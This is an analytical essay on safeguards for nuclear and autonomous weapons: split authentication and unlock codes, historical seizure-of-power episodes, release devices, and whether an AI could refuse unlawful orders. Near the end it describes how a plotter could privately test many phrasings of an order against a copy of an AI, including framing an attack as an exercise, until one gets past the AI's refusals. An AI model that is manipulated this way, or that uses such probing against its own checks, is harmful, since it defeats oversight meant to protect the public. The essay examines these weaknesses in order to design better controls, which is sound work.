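Renewal would ease this dilemma. Any surviving command post with the codes could extend the permission, so the weapons would lock only if no message got through during the whole period. Suppose a post has an even chance of reaching a submarine in any hour, independently of the other hours. The chance of failing for six hours in a row is 1 in 64, and for 12 hours, 1 in 4,096. A 12-hour limit would therefore allow for a good deal of bad radio reception and still be much shorter than a voyage back to port. These odds would not apply if an attack had destroyed every post, because then every attempt would fail for the same reason.

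Automatic relocking would close the remaining locks after a set number of launches, which would suit a submarine ordered to fire one missile out of many. But a missile can leave its tube and still fail. The equipment would count that as a launch, and the crew would need a new code to try again.

Blair and colleagues conclude that no system can be both flexible enough for a nuclear war and invulnerable to unauthorised launch, which seems right. They add that the only way to ensure weapons are used as the president prescribes is to rely less on limited strikes, and that nuclear weapons should serve solely to deter existential threats. This goes further than their argument supports if the aim is to reduce the risk rather than remove it. Expiring codes would leave some danger of both failures, but a president might reasonably prefer that to releasing a universal code that works for months.

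The US government is moving in the opposite direction from their advice. In August 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, said that a review of nuclear forces would examine "rationally employable, limited options", according to the Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026). The association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) reports that he wants them for regional crises in which American interests are "non-existential". Colby said that he had no policy change to announce yet and that the Pentagon would not publish the review, according to Breaking Defense (2026). Outsiders may therefore never learn whether the review covers what happens to the unlock codes after a limited strike.

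### Four limits on a permission

Any permission to use a weapon can be limited by weapon, target, number of uses, and duration. The next table compares a universal code in one missile squadron with a narrow permission to strike a single target.

| Limit | Universal code | Narrow permission |
|---|---|---|
| Which weapons | All 50 missiles | Three named missiles |
| Which targets | Any stored in the missiles' memory | One |
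| How many uses | 50 launches | One, with two more if earlier missiles fail |
| How long | Until the next code change, which may be almost a year away | 12 hours |

Selective codes can enforce the first limit. Blair and colleagues say that these codes also restrict crews to specific targets, but do not explain how. A missile in a silo can fly only once, so it needs no separate limit on the number of uses. A submarine with many missiles does need one, as would an armed drone that can return and reload. No public source describes an American nuclear lock that closes by itself after a set time.

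Military planners used similar limits during the Cold War. The U.S. Army's *FM 101-31-1*, a manual for battlefield nuclear weapons, told commanders to request them in a "package" with four parameters: the number of weapons of each yield, the purpose, the time and the area. After higher authorities had approved and released a package, commanders could adjust it within its scope without asking again. That gave them some of the flexibility that a president might otherwise be tempted to provide by releasing too much.

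A later manual, the U.S. Army's *FM 100-30*, says that tight limits on area and time would help the enemy recognise a limited response and react accordingly. These limits were instructions for people to follow. If a nuclear artillery shell had a lock, the lock could keep a crew from using the shell without the code, but once the crew had the code, only discipline kept it from firing at the wrong place or too late.

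## Whether separate codes can stop a seizure of power

A crew that fires too late or at the wrong target misuses permission it was given, whereas people who seize power want the authority to give permission. The weapons may be more useful to them as a threat than to fire. Such crises are fairly common in nuclear-armed countries. *Nuclear Weapons Security Crises* (Sokolski and Tertrais, 2013) counts nine countries that have built nuclear weapons, excluding Israel. Political upheaval has affected the security or control of the weapons in four of them: China, France, Pakistan and the Soviet Union.

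Separate codes look like a defence. The claim is that if no single group holds both the authentication code and the unlock code, no single group can take control of the weapons. It depends on four premises:

1. The custodians of the two codes are independent of each other.
2. Neither custodian can obtain or replace the other's code.
3. Nobody can dismiss or coerce a custodian in time to matter.
4. Launch crews will not act without a valid order.

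Custodians may be independent only on paper. Wellerstein (2019), in *NC3 Decision Making*, a comparison of nuclear command systems, says that China apparently requires the heads of two civilian committees to start a nuclear strike, but the same man heads both. Israel may require the prime minister and the defence minister to agree. When the prime minister is also defence minister, another minister takes the second role, which seems a much better rule. In France, the president reportedly has half of the codes that unlock the weapons, and a senior officer on his staff has the other half. If so, the French "engagement codes" are at least partly unlock codes. An officer who works for the president every day is not very independent of him.

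A custodian who refuses an order may be dismissed. Suppose, for illustration, that nine in ten officers would refuse a certain order, and that a president can replace each one who refuses and ask the next. His chance of finding a willing officer is 10 per cent with the first, 41 per cent among the first five, and 65 per cent among the first ten. He would not have time to do this with missiles already on their way, but he can take as long as he likes if he starts the crisis himself.

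### A president, his commanders and a launch crew

A president acting against advice can prove who he is but has no unlock code. This does little to restrain him, because the officers who hold the unlock codes are supposed to send them when he gives a lawful order. Bruce Blair argues in his 2018 article for the Arms Control Association that the procedure concentrates authority and stresses speed so much that a president could rush his commanders into a first strike without apparent cause.

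The Pentagon's war room normally sends the launch order to the crews and Strategic Command at the same time. The head of Strategic Command could try to send a termination order, but Blair thinks it would almost certainly arrive too late. The commander could withhold the launch order only if his headquarters had taken over from the war room. The senior officer on duty in the war room is normally a colonel, so the person best placed to refuse the president's order may be many ranks below the head of Strategic Command.

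The Secretary of Defense has no veto and may not be in the chain of command. Wellerstein (2017), in *The President and the Bomb, Part III*, found a 2015 Air Force doctrine document in which the order goes from the president through the chairman of the Joint Chiefs to the commanders and then the forces. William Perry, a former secretary, also said the secretary was not in the chain of command.

Officers must refuse an illegal order, but the penalty for refusing a legal one in wartime can be death, as Knight-Boyle notes, so they have a strong reason to give a president the benefit of the doubt. Greg Weaver, a former Pentagon nuclear planner, told her that he was not very worried about a president who went crazy and ordered a launch. He thought there was much less protection against a president who behaved erratically during a war.

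A president who tried to stay on after losing office would be in a weaker position. His code works only while the officers who check it accept it, so they would have to decide whose card to recognise, and they could not settle that by checking a code.

Senior commanders acting without the president are better placed, at least technically, because any centre that can draft a launch order has access to both kinds of code. The premise that neither custodian can obtain the other's code is therefore false in those centres, and also aboard the president's airborne command post, which, Blair writes, carries everything needed to issue and transmit an order. The commanders would need enough people in one centre to get around the two-person rule, and they would have to act before loyal officers elsewhere noticed.

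Blair says submarines would surface to confirm a launch order that arrived when nobody had raised the alert level, which may be another obstacle. Surfacing to confirm could expose a forged order or give officers time to question a reckless one. But it would help against disloyal commanders only if the crew reached someone outside the plot, and Blair does not say whom they would ask.

Separating the codes works best against a launch crew acting alone. Even a crew willing to launch lacks the unlock code, and a land-based crew also needs a second vote.

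The Air Force has tried to make sure that crews obey valid orders. In the early 1970s Major Harold Hering, who was training to be a missile launch officer, asked how he could know that an order from the president was lawful and sane. He kept asking, and according to Wellerstein, the Air Force forced him out. A crew selected in this way is unlikely to fire without an order, but also unlikely to question an order that disloyal commanders send with the right codes.

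| Who acts | Authentication code | Unlock code | Whose help is still necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| President against advice | His own card | None, but he can order its release | Officers at a command centre, and the crews |
| Commanders without the president | The codes that match the crews' cards | Yes | Enough staff in one centre, and crews who believe the order |
| One launch crew | Its own sealed card | None until the command releases it | Someone with the unlock code and, for land-based missiles, a second crew |

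### The French bomb in the Algiers putsch

France had tested only three nuclear devices by April 1961, and its arrangements for controlling them were rudimentary. According to Sokolski and Tertrais, President Charles de Gaulle thought his voice was distinctive enough for commanders to recognize his orders. Tertrais, a French strategist, reconstructs that month's events in a chapter of their book.

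On the night of 21 April, four generals who opposed Algerian independence from France began a coup in Algiers. At Reggan, in the Sahara, scientists were preparing France's fourth nuclear test. They had postponed it to 1 May because the device was not ready, but de Gaulle now wanted it sooner.

Paris told General Jean Thiry, who was in charge of the test, to go ahead. Maurice Challe, the leader of the coup and a fellow air force general, asked him to wait, reportedly adding that the bomb would "always be useful". The commander of French forces in the Sahara joined the rebels and put more pressure on Thiry. Thiry hesitated, then exploded the device at 6.05 am on 25 April. The generals in Algiers had given up about four hours earlier, but nobody at Reggan knew that.

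An authentication code would not have helped Thiry much. He could have used it to confirm which of the two orders came from Paris, but he already knew that, and he would still have had to decide whom to obey.

An unlock code kept in Paris would have been more useful, because rebels who captured the device could not have set it off. They would have struggled even without a lock, because the nuclear part and the conventional explosives were stored separately, the equipment for assembling them was in a tower some 50 kilometres away, and nobody had designed the device to work anywhere else. But people at the base were afraid that the rebels would use the bomb for blackmail. A locked bomb might have been nearly as good for that as a working one, since few outsiders would have known the difference.

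The written evidence covers only part of this story. A document from the French atomic energy commission confirms the postponement to 1 May and dates the formal order to fire early to 23 April. An officer at the base remembers the decision being made a day earlier. Challe's remark comes from the physicist Yves Rocard's 1988 memoirs. Some witnesses say that Thiry sided with the rebels for a day, and others say that he was deliberately vague with Challe. The French presidential archives open to researchers contain no details of the episode.

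Tertrais disputes the popular account that France detonated the bomb to keep it from the rebels. He thinks it was never really at risk and that de Gaulle brought the test forward to show who was in charge. Three men who had worked with de Gaulle said much the same in interviews in the 1990s, which are decent evidence, though they took place more than 30 years after the event. But Tertrais does think that Thiry chose the day partly because he feared the bomb would be captured. The test also looks rushed, since it yielded about one kiloton when the scientists had expected at least six.

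De Gaulle kept control because Thiry eventually obeyed him, the base was remote, and the coup collapsed. The rebels never seriously tried to take the device by force, so the episode cannot show whether a lock would have stopped them.

In Moscow in August 1991, plotters isolated President Mikhail Gorbachev and took away his portable launch console. Nikolai Sokov argues in the same book that this needed only three men: the head of the KGB, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. Sokolski and Tertrais report in their introduction that the heads of the three strategic services cut the plotters off from the command system, but Sokov thinks the plotters could bypass them.

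### Unofficial vetoes in Washington

Officials in the United States have twice tried to prevent a president from launching nuclear weapons without their involvement. In 1974, in Richard Nixon's last months as president, Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger reportedly told officers to check with him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger before carrying out a launch order. Knight-Boyle states this as fact, citing a newspaper obituary of Schlesinger. Blair says only that it "reportedly" happened, and that the instruction covered any strange order from Nixon. Neither cites a written instruction, so the story may rest on what people later remembered.

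The evidence for January 2021 is better. After supporters of President Trump attacked the Capitol, General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, reviewed the launch procedures and told officers in the nuclear command system to call him if the president gave a nuclear order. He defended his actions before a congressional committee that September.

Neither Schlesinger nor Milley had a veto. Knight-Boyle points out that officers would not have been obliged to follow either man's instructions, and that neither might have been able to do much even if somebody had called him. Milley might have learned of a launch only a minute before it happened.

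By intervening, both men were trying to gain some control over weapons that only the president may order anyone to use. Their motives may have been good, but a plotter could give the same instruction to the same officers. Blair calls the 1974 intervention possibly prudent, but legally dubious, unreliable and a bad precedent. His assessment seems fair, and it is a good reason to decide in advance who may stop an order.

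### Adding a second approver

In 2018, Blair thought no single reform would be enough. He considered one proposal, by the scholars Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman, to be strong. It would require the Secretary of Defense to confirm that an order for first use of nuclear weapons came from the president, and the attorney general to certify that it was legal, before the order could be carried out. Blair thought this would also help against hackers who forged a presidential order. But he warned that the legal check could become a formality unless officials set firm guidelines beforehand.

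Whether extra approvals would restrain disloyal commanders depends on who checks them. Suppose the attorney general must approve a launch with his own code. If only the command centre checks that code, officers there can leave him out and still write a launch message that the crews would accept. He would be an obstacle only if the crews also had to check his code, or if he held part of the unlock code.

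The choice of approver matters too. A president can dismiss the Secretary of Defense and the attorney general, but not the vice president or the Speaker of the House. Three members of the Union of Concerned Scientists have proposed that the vice president and the Speaker, or whoever else is first and second in line to succeed the president, should have to agree to any nuclear order. According to Wellerstein, the president could decide alone if nobody could reach them in a reasonable time.

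A bill from Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu would go further and forbid first use unless Congress had declared war and specifically authorised it. Blair objected that Congress might take too long if a country such as North Korea were about to strike. Once Congress had approved, the president could still make a terrible decision alone. Markey and Lieu reintroduced the bill in January 2025. That May, Representative Scott Peters introduced a narrower bill that would require the Secretary of Defense to certify to Congress that a first-strike order was valid and legal. Knight-Boyle doubts that Congress would pass any such reform.

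Critics object that extra approvals take time. According to Blair, a president under attack might have six minutes or less to decide, after a briefing as short as 30 seconds. Betts and Waxman therefore exempt orders given "under conditions of enemy attack", but Knight-Boyle asks who would decide whether those conditions existed. Arguing about that could use up the time the exemption is meant to save. Blair's proposal to scrap land-based missiles and rely mainly on submarines would remove much of the time pressure, because submarines can wait for months. This would help more than requiring another approval, but it would eliminate a whole branch of the nuclear forces.

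Another objection is that a second approver could weaken deterrence. An enemy might hope to prevent retaliation by killing the approver, or the president and the approver might fail to agree. Wellerstein replies that the system could return to one-person control in circumstances defined in advance, so an enemy would have less to gain. But the same rule would give a president who wanted sole control a reason to make the approvers hard to reach. The rule would have to distinguish a vice president killed by an enemy from one whom someone had deliberately cut off from communication.

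The objection about civilian control is strongest against a military veto. Early in the nuclear age, American leaders gave the decision to the president partly because they expected generals to be more willing than civilians to use the bomb. A formal veto would give a general power over an elected president. Wellerstein points out that requiring two civilians to agree would avoid this, but Knight-Boyle still objects to giving unelected officials a veto. She also thinks courts would probably reject any veto over the commander-in-chief. Wellerstein finds the law less clear, because the Constitution divides military power between the president and Congress, and no statute sets a procedure for using nuclear weapons.

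He also asks why people who trust officers to refuse a bad order would not make that veto official. It is a good question, because commanders should know who may refuse if officers really have that power, and nobody should count on a refusal if they don't.

### How many people have to know

A plot becomes harder with every person who has to know about it. Suppose that each person the plotters approach has an 80 per cent chance of joining, independently of the others. The plotters then have a 51 per cent chance of recruiting everyone they need if they need three people, an 11 per cent chance if they need ten, and about a 1 per cent chance if they need 20.

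A large American launch would involve far more than 20 people, but most of them could unknowingly help a plot if they believed that the order was genuine.

The two kinds of code have opposite effects on how many people must knowingly join a plot. If the unlock code is held elsewhere, a plotting crew must also win over someone at the command, who probably doesn't know the crew or share its grievances. An authentication code can reduce the number of people plotting commanders must recruit, because a few officers can use it to send a message that loyal crews will obey without knowing they are helping a plot.

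The codes are the main protection against a crew acting alone. They do little to stop commanders who can use both codes, and the main protection then is that one of the officers in the room might object or raise the alarm. They do almost nothing to stop a president, because the people with the codes are there to carry out his orders. Only those people can stop him, by questioning an order and, if necessary, refusing it.

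Keeping control of the weapons for weeks would be harder than firing them once. The new rulers would need guards, technicians and crews to keep working for them, and by then everyone would have heard about the seizure. At Reggan in 1961, the staff bulletins quoted statements from both Algiers and Paris, so even the most junior soldier knew there were two sides to choose from.

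## What changes when a machine receives the order

The soldiers at Reggan could choose a side because the order to explode the bomb had to pass through people. With an autonomous weapon, an order may pass through very few people. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated", can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon may find and track targets and time the shot, but it attacks only targets that a person has selected. For example, a drone is semi-autonomous if a pilot picks out each vehicle on a screen, but autonomous if a crew sends it to attack any tank of a certain model, even if an operator can watch and call off the attack.

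International forums have no agreed definition of autonomous weapons (Congressional Research Service, 2026). In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) favors updating the American definitions rather than replacing them.

Once someone has activated an autonomous weapon, it can attack without anyone else's agreement. Codes can therefore restrain it only at activation or inside the machine.

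### Forces and rules in late 2026

On 30 September 2026 US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's 12th combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*). It would put scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. A memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the target for initial operations (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January.

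A new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress, but the memo says that without legislation the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". It describes the command's business as "unmanned capabilities", which covers remotely piloted drones as well as autonomous weapons, so it is unclear how much of the force would choose its own targets. Vincent's account of the memo does not mention who would validate orders or enable weapons.

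The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, also ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the directive has never had a fixed revision cycle before. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth that a rapid update might shorten testing or limit human judgement. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports similar worries among other Democrats in Congress, after the Pentagon used AI-powered systems in large operations in Venezuela and Iran. It is unclear whether the department met the September deadline, and some of the directive's January 2023 requirements may no longer apply.

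The 2023 version of the directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each attack. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that its commander intended, or else stop or request more input from an operator. These limits resemble those in the Army's Cold War packages for battlefield nuclear weapons, except that the machine has to stay within them.

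The directive requires tamper protection and cybersecurity in proportion to the harm that could follow if "unauthorized parties" interfered with the weapon. It does not define the term, which fits a hacker or an enemy much better than a commander with valid credentials who uses his drones against his own government. The directive also requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates these weapons to follow the law of war and the rules of engagement, but that requirement applies to people, and a plotter could ignore it.

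The controls must give trained operators clear procedures for switching functions on and off, and the department must be able to disengage or deactivate AI systems that behave in unintended ways. These requirements help if the machine goes wrong and the operator is loyal, but not if the operator is part of a plot.

The directive requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before they enter service, although the deputy secretary can waive this for an urgent military need. It does not require an unlock code, a second person or separate custodians. The omission is understandable because the policy covers everything from guided munitions to armed vehicles, and nuclear-style locks on all of them would be absurd. But the directive leaves the designers of each weapon to decide whether to include such safeguards.

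The directive also applies only to the Department of Defense. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* points out that the directive does not cover the CIA, law enforcement or border control. Those forces might be more useful than the Department of Defense's to anyone trying to take power inside the country.

Congress has focused on human judgement. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill would write the directive's phrase into law and require weapons to let people exercise "ultimate human responsibility", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. A House bill from July 2026, the *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act*, would add procedures on top of the directive. Britain uses a different phrase, "appropriate human oversight", according to The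 Cove, an Australian Army website. Someone could perhaps meet that standard by watching a weapon without deciding anything.

### From codes to signatures and switches

An autonomous weapon has no officers to compare two cards, so the system itself has to check whether an order is genuine. This check, called command validation, is its equivalent of an authentication code. The obvious method is to have software check a digital signature.

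To use digital signatures, the sender creates two mathematically linked keys. He keeps the private key secret and uses it to calculate a signature from the text of the order. A weapon with the public key can check that the signature matches the text, but nobody can feasibly make a new signature with the public key. If someone changes one digit of a target's coordinates, the signature no longer matches. Digital signatures suit a machine that an enemy might capture, because the public key would not help him forge orders, whereas a shared secret, such as the code on a sealed authenticator, could. The order also needs a serial number or an expiry time, because an enemy could record a genuine order and send it again.

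Enabling corresponds to the unlock code, and designers could attach it to the release hardware, a software licence, the mission data or a communications link. An unlock code stops a crew that is willing to fire from doing so without the code. In an autonomous weapon, software replaces that crew, so an enabling condition gives real protection only if the weapon cannot fire until the condition is met, even when an attacker fully controls the main computer.

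A switch in the release hardware can pass this test. A small, separate device withholds power from the launcher or the warhead's arming circuit until the device receives an enabling token, which is a signed, limited permission that expires. Software on the main computer can request power but cannot supply it.

A software licence usually fails because an attacker who controls the main computer can remove the check that stops the targeting program from starting without one. A licence is stronger if the weapon depends on a program that a company runs on its own servers, because the company can then cut off access. But under the presidential memorandum, no company or adversary may be able to prevent the use of AI that American forces depend on for their missions. The memorandum also prohibits disabling, degrading or materially changing such AI without the government's knowledge and approval.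 Under this policy a contractor could not be an independent custodian of the enabling token, though another part of the government still could.

Encrypting mission data gives partial protection. An attacker can delete a check, but that does not decrypt the maps and target descriptions the weapon needs. He might have his own, though, especially if he wants to use the weapon in his own country.

A weapon that depends on a communications link can fire only while it keeps receiving a signal. The custodian can withdraw permission in seconds by stopping the signal, which would solve the problem of taking back unlock codes after a limited strike. But an enemy can disarm the weapon by jamming the link, and militaries want autonomous weapons partly because they can operate without a link. A token that lasts an hour or two would be a compromise, but the custodian would have to wait for it to expire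 before permission ended.

Coded switches for autonomous weapons are not a new idea. Musandu (2014), an independent researcher in Nairobi, proposed one that works roughly like this:

1. The weapon's sensors pick up a possible target and record its position, behaviour and markings.
2. The software turns this information into a "codified key" with many segments, including the weapon's identity, the time and whether the target is hostile.
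3. The key triggers a switching rule, which may allow an attack, forbid it or ask a human operator to carry it out.
4. If one key triggers several rules, the weapon treats this as a clash and waits for a new key.

Other rules would disarm or destroy the weapon after capture. Musandu also wanted switches on both the drone and each missile it carries, a sensible step towards separate hardware.

But the weapon creates these keys itself from what its sensors detect, so nobody outside it has a secret to withhold. The switch is meant to prevent attacks on the wrong target. It would do little against someone who controlled the software, because they could change how the weapon makes its keys or what the rules allow. Musandu did expect tampering or deception to cause some "induced attacks".

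### Two checks on one computer

A launch crew can doubt an order that has passed every check. An officer who shared Major Hering's doubts could hesitate, call someone or leave his key unturned. A program that only checks signatures can do none of this, because it gets the same result whether the order comes from a lawful president, a president who has refused to leave office or a general who has stolen the signing key.

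Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes that commanders decide in advance what an autonomous system may do in future situations. They would record these decisions in an "advance control directive", modelled on the advance care directive, in which a patient sets out what treatment he wants if he later becomes unable to decide. They would first study the system in simulations, slowed down for very fast weapons and sped up for very slow ones. This seems a good way to apply human judgement to a weapon that acts faster than anyone can think. It is less helpful against a seizure of power, because the people who wrote the directive may not foresee who will be giving the orders when the weapon acts.

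A program that only checks signatures is like a crew that obeys every authenticated order without judging it. If someone changes the program to accept every order, it becomes like a crew willing to act without a valid one, and only the lack of an unlock code can stop it. Unlike a human crew, software will not report a plotter. Requiring an unlock code therefore matters even more for machines than for people.

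If one computer on the weapon checks both the command key and the enabling key, whoever controls its software can turn off both checks without stealing either key. This is true even if the designers give the two keys to custodians who distrust each other.

The table compares two intruders. One has stolen the key that signs orders, and the other can install software on the weapon's main computer. In each case the custodian has not yet enabled the weapon.

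| Arrangement | Thief with the command key | Intruder who controls the main computer's software |
|---|---|---|
| One computer, one key for both purposes | Can make it fire | Can make it fire |
| One computer, separate keys | Cannot make it fire | Can make it fire |
| Separate computers and keys, but one update system | Cannot make it fire | Can make it fire by updating both computers |
| Separate computers, keys and update systems | Cannot make it fire | Cannot make it fire |

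Separation therefore requires separate hardware as well as separate keys, and the two pieces of hardware must not take software updates from the same source. The main computer should be able to pass a token to the release device, but not change the device's program or the public key it uses to check tokens.

This conflicts somewhat with the directive, which requires officials to verify, before an AI-equipped weapon enters service, that technicians can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Fast reprogramming would help fix a drone that mistakes ambulances for tanks, but it would also let anyone who takes over the update system quickly change the whole fleet. The directive calls for testing after changes to check that they haven't degraded critical safety features, though a plotter would presumably skip the tests. Designers could resolve most of the conflict by keeping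 the main computer easy to update while making the release device very hard to update.

A computer that handles both authentication and unlocking need not be on the weapon. CSIS argues that the Pentagon should treat the "kill chain", the software that connects sensors, decisions and weapons, as a weapon system in its own right. If the same network both signed orders and issued enabling tokens, an intruder could use thousands of drones without touching any of them, even if each had a well-designed release device. The American command centres that can obtain both nuclear codes have the same weakness, but a nuclear launch normally still needs crews.

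A separate release device offers limited protection, because once a custodian has enabled a weapon, the main computer controls how it is used. In a major war, custodians might keep most of the force enabled. The token then restricts only how much an intruder can do. The device can check the weapon's serial number and count the shots. It can also enforce an expiry time, but it needs its own clock to do so, or an intruder could keep the token valid indefinitely by giving the device a false time.

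Limiting the target is much harder. Without its own sensors, the device cannot detect what the weapon is aimed at, and the main computer could give it a false position. Its own satellite navigation receiver would help it enforce a permitted area, though an enemy can fake those signals too. The lock also does not stop someone from crashing the drone into a crowd.

### Could the weapon refuse an unlawful order?

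The argument so far applies to a machine that can only check signatures. Modern AI systems can also read an order, compare it with the law and explain what is wrong with it, so perhaps an AI could question a correctly signed order, which a signature check cannot do.

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan, Tay and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments should require AI agents in high-stakes roles, including government work, to refuse illegal actions even when the people they serve demand them. Older proposals relied on translating a few laws into computer code. O'Keefe and colleagues think AI systems can now work with the ordinary text of the law, which makes a much broader duty possible.

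Using an AI to check weapons orders would have some advantages. It could examine every order in seconds, and fear of a court martial or a lost pension would not affect its decision. It might also apply the law more accurately than a young missile officer. If the AI could only refuse orders, mistakenly approving one would leave things no worse than having no AI check, provided that the check had not replaced another safeguard.

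An AI can judge an order only from the information it has, and the people giving the order may control much of that information. An AI that received only coordinates and a time would be no better able than an American launch crew to judge whether the order was lawful. A long explanation would give it more to examine, but a dishonest commander could write a false one.

An AI could also be wrong about whether an order is real. Suppose testers tell a model it is in a simulation, but a mistake in the set-up connects it to real systems. If the model gives more weight to the testers' description than to signs that the systems are real, it could do real damage.

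The same mistake would undermine any plan to rely on the AI to refuse. If a plotter could persuade the AI that an attack on the parliament was an exercise, he would not have to persuade it that the attack was lawful. The story would be plausible because militaries run exercises all the time.

Developers could try to train an AI to refuse unlawful orders whether or not it thought they were real. Such refusals would rarely disrupt exercises, because commanders have few good reasons to rehearse an unlawful attack. Separate enabling would also help. If the custodian issued no tokens for exercises, the weapons could not fire during one, even if the AI mistook it for a real attack.

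A plotter can also practise on an AI in a way that he cannot practise on people. If he asks 50 officers whether they would join a coup, one of them will probably report him. If he has his own copy of the AI, he can try 50 versions of the order in private. Suppose that the AI refuses 95 per cent of such versions, and that each try is independent. His chance of finding at least one that works is

1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 0.92

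or 92 per cent. He could then send the successful version to every weapon that runs the same model. Human crews differ from one another, so an explanation that convinces one may fail with the next. Copies of one model are likely to make the same mistake together.

Refusal has the same weakness as a check on the main computer, because someone who can replace the model can install one that never refuses. The government also might not accept a model that a company had trained to refuse. Lawyers could argue that a refusal lets a company "prevent use" of a system the military depends on, which the presidential memorandum forbids. They could also argue the opposite, because the memorandum defines the chain of command as serving a "lawful objective" and requires AI to operate within the law. Either way, the government would probably want to control what the model refuses, and a leader with that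 control could remove the refusals.

The AI could also wrongly refuse a lawful order. An enemy might learn what makes it refuse and stage those conditions, for instance by painting hospital symbols on an arms depot. A weapon that often refused lawful orders would fail the "always" half of the always/never rule, and commanders would soon ask for a way to override it. An AI reviewer seems useful as an extra check, but it is a poor replacement for a person or for a lock that someone else controls.

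### Old signatures and proved programs

Digital signatures are only as good as the mathematics behind them. RSA, one of the oldest methods, relies on the difficulty of working out which two prime numbers somebody has multiplied together. Take 3 and 11, whose product is 33. The public key is 33 with the exponent 3, and the private key is the exponent 7. To sign order number 4, the sender raises it to the seventh power and keeps the remainder after division by 33:

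4^7 = 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 16

The weapon receives the order, 4, and the signature, 16. It raises the signature to the public exponent:

16^3 = 4,096, which leaves a remainder of 4

The result matches the order, so the weapon accepts it. Anyone who realises that 33 is 3 × 11 can find the private key. Subtracting one from each prime and multiplying the results gives 20, and the private key is a number that leaves a remainder of 1 when multiplied by 3 and divided by 20. Seven works, because 3 × 7 = 21. The security comes from size, since a 1024-bit key uses a number of about 309 digits instead of the number 33. Real systems also add further protections before signing.

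Cryptographers have long considered 1024-bit RSA keys too short for new systems, so a new weapon should not use them. But weapons can stay in service for decades, and a signature method that is secure when engineers install it may become insecure before the weapon is retired.

Engineers need a way to replace the signature method and the keys. Anyone who can install a new public key can decide whose orders the weapon accepts, so that ability needs as much protection as the private key. Command validation and enabling should also use different methods. If both used the same kind of signature, one mathematical discovery could break them both at once, however carefully the custodians had guarded their keys.

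Release devices could use one-time tags like those of Gilbert and colleagues, which no computer can break by calculation. The device would have to contain the secret used to make the tag, so a captured weapon would reveal it. If every weapon had a different secret, the captor could not use it on the others.

AI may also make the checking programs more trustworthy. In formal verification, engineers prove mathematically that a program has a certain property for every input it could receive, and a separate program, the proof checker, confirms the proof is valid. This can be slow, and verifying the seL4 kernel, the small program at the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. An AI could speed up the work by writing the proofs. Engineers would not have to trust the AI, because the proof checker would reject a faulty proof.

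A proof might show, for example, that a program cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. That limit would be awkward for a large program, but it matters much less for a release device that reads one short token at a time. Being unable to crash is not enough, however. The designers would also want to prove something like this:

power on → valid token, right weapon, shots remaining, time not expired

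The program never turns on the power unless all four conditions hold, and it is realistic to prove this for a few hundred lines of code. Nobody knows how to write "recognises an unlawful order" as a mathematical property, let alone prove it for a large AI model. That is a strong reason to keep the release device small and leave the AI on the other computer.

The proof applies only to the program that the engineers checked. It would not protect against a technician who replaced the chip or loaded another program onto it, so the device would still need tamper protection and at least two people present whenever someone opened it.

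## Separate bodies for commanding and enabling an autonomous force

Even a perfect release device cannot restrain a disloyal command that issues its own enabling tokens, so someone outside the command has to issue them. Armed forces already depend on outsiders for some of what they need to fight, and two recent disputes give an idea of how much control an outsider can have.

### Starlink near Crimea

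After Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Ukrainian forces came to rely on Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX. That September, Ukraine sent sea drones full of explosives towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. Their operators steered them over Starlink but lost the connection near the coast, and the drones washed ashore without exploding.

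Walter Isaacson wrote in his 2023 biography of Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, that Musk had told engineers to switch off coverage within 100 kilometres of the Crimean coast. Musk replied that coverage there had never been on, and that he had refused an emergency request to activate it. Isaacson accepted the correction. In July 2025 Reuters, citing three unnamed people, reported that Musk had ordered a cut in coverage during a Ukrainian counter-offensive in late September 2022. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

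SpaceX certainly had the technical ability to deny the sea drones a connection, because it runs the satellites and a terminal works only where and while the company allows. Withdrawing a connection and declining to provide one had the same effect on the drones. But SpaceX controlled only the link. It had no control over the explosives, and it could not have stopped a drone able to steer itself to Sevastopol by denying it a connection.

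The episode is a poor model for a second body. Musk said he had not wanted SpaceX to be complicit in a major act of war. That reason was serious, but it was one businessman's, and Ukraine had no agreed rule to hold him to. In June 2023 the Pentagon said it had a contract with SpaceX for service in Ukraine, which presumably gave the American government more say.

### What Anthropic could switch off

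The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, is better documented because both sides had to submit evidence to judges. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, lists intelligence analysis and simulation among Claude's military uses. The company's terms for the Pentagon also allowed offensive cyber operations but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

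In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Anthropic refused to drop its last two limits. On 3 March Hegseth formally labelled the company a supply chain risk, a legal category for suppliers who might sabotage or disrupt sensitive systems. The department gave its units 180 days to remove Claude.

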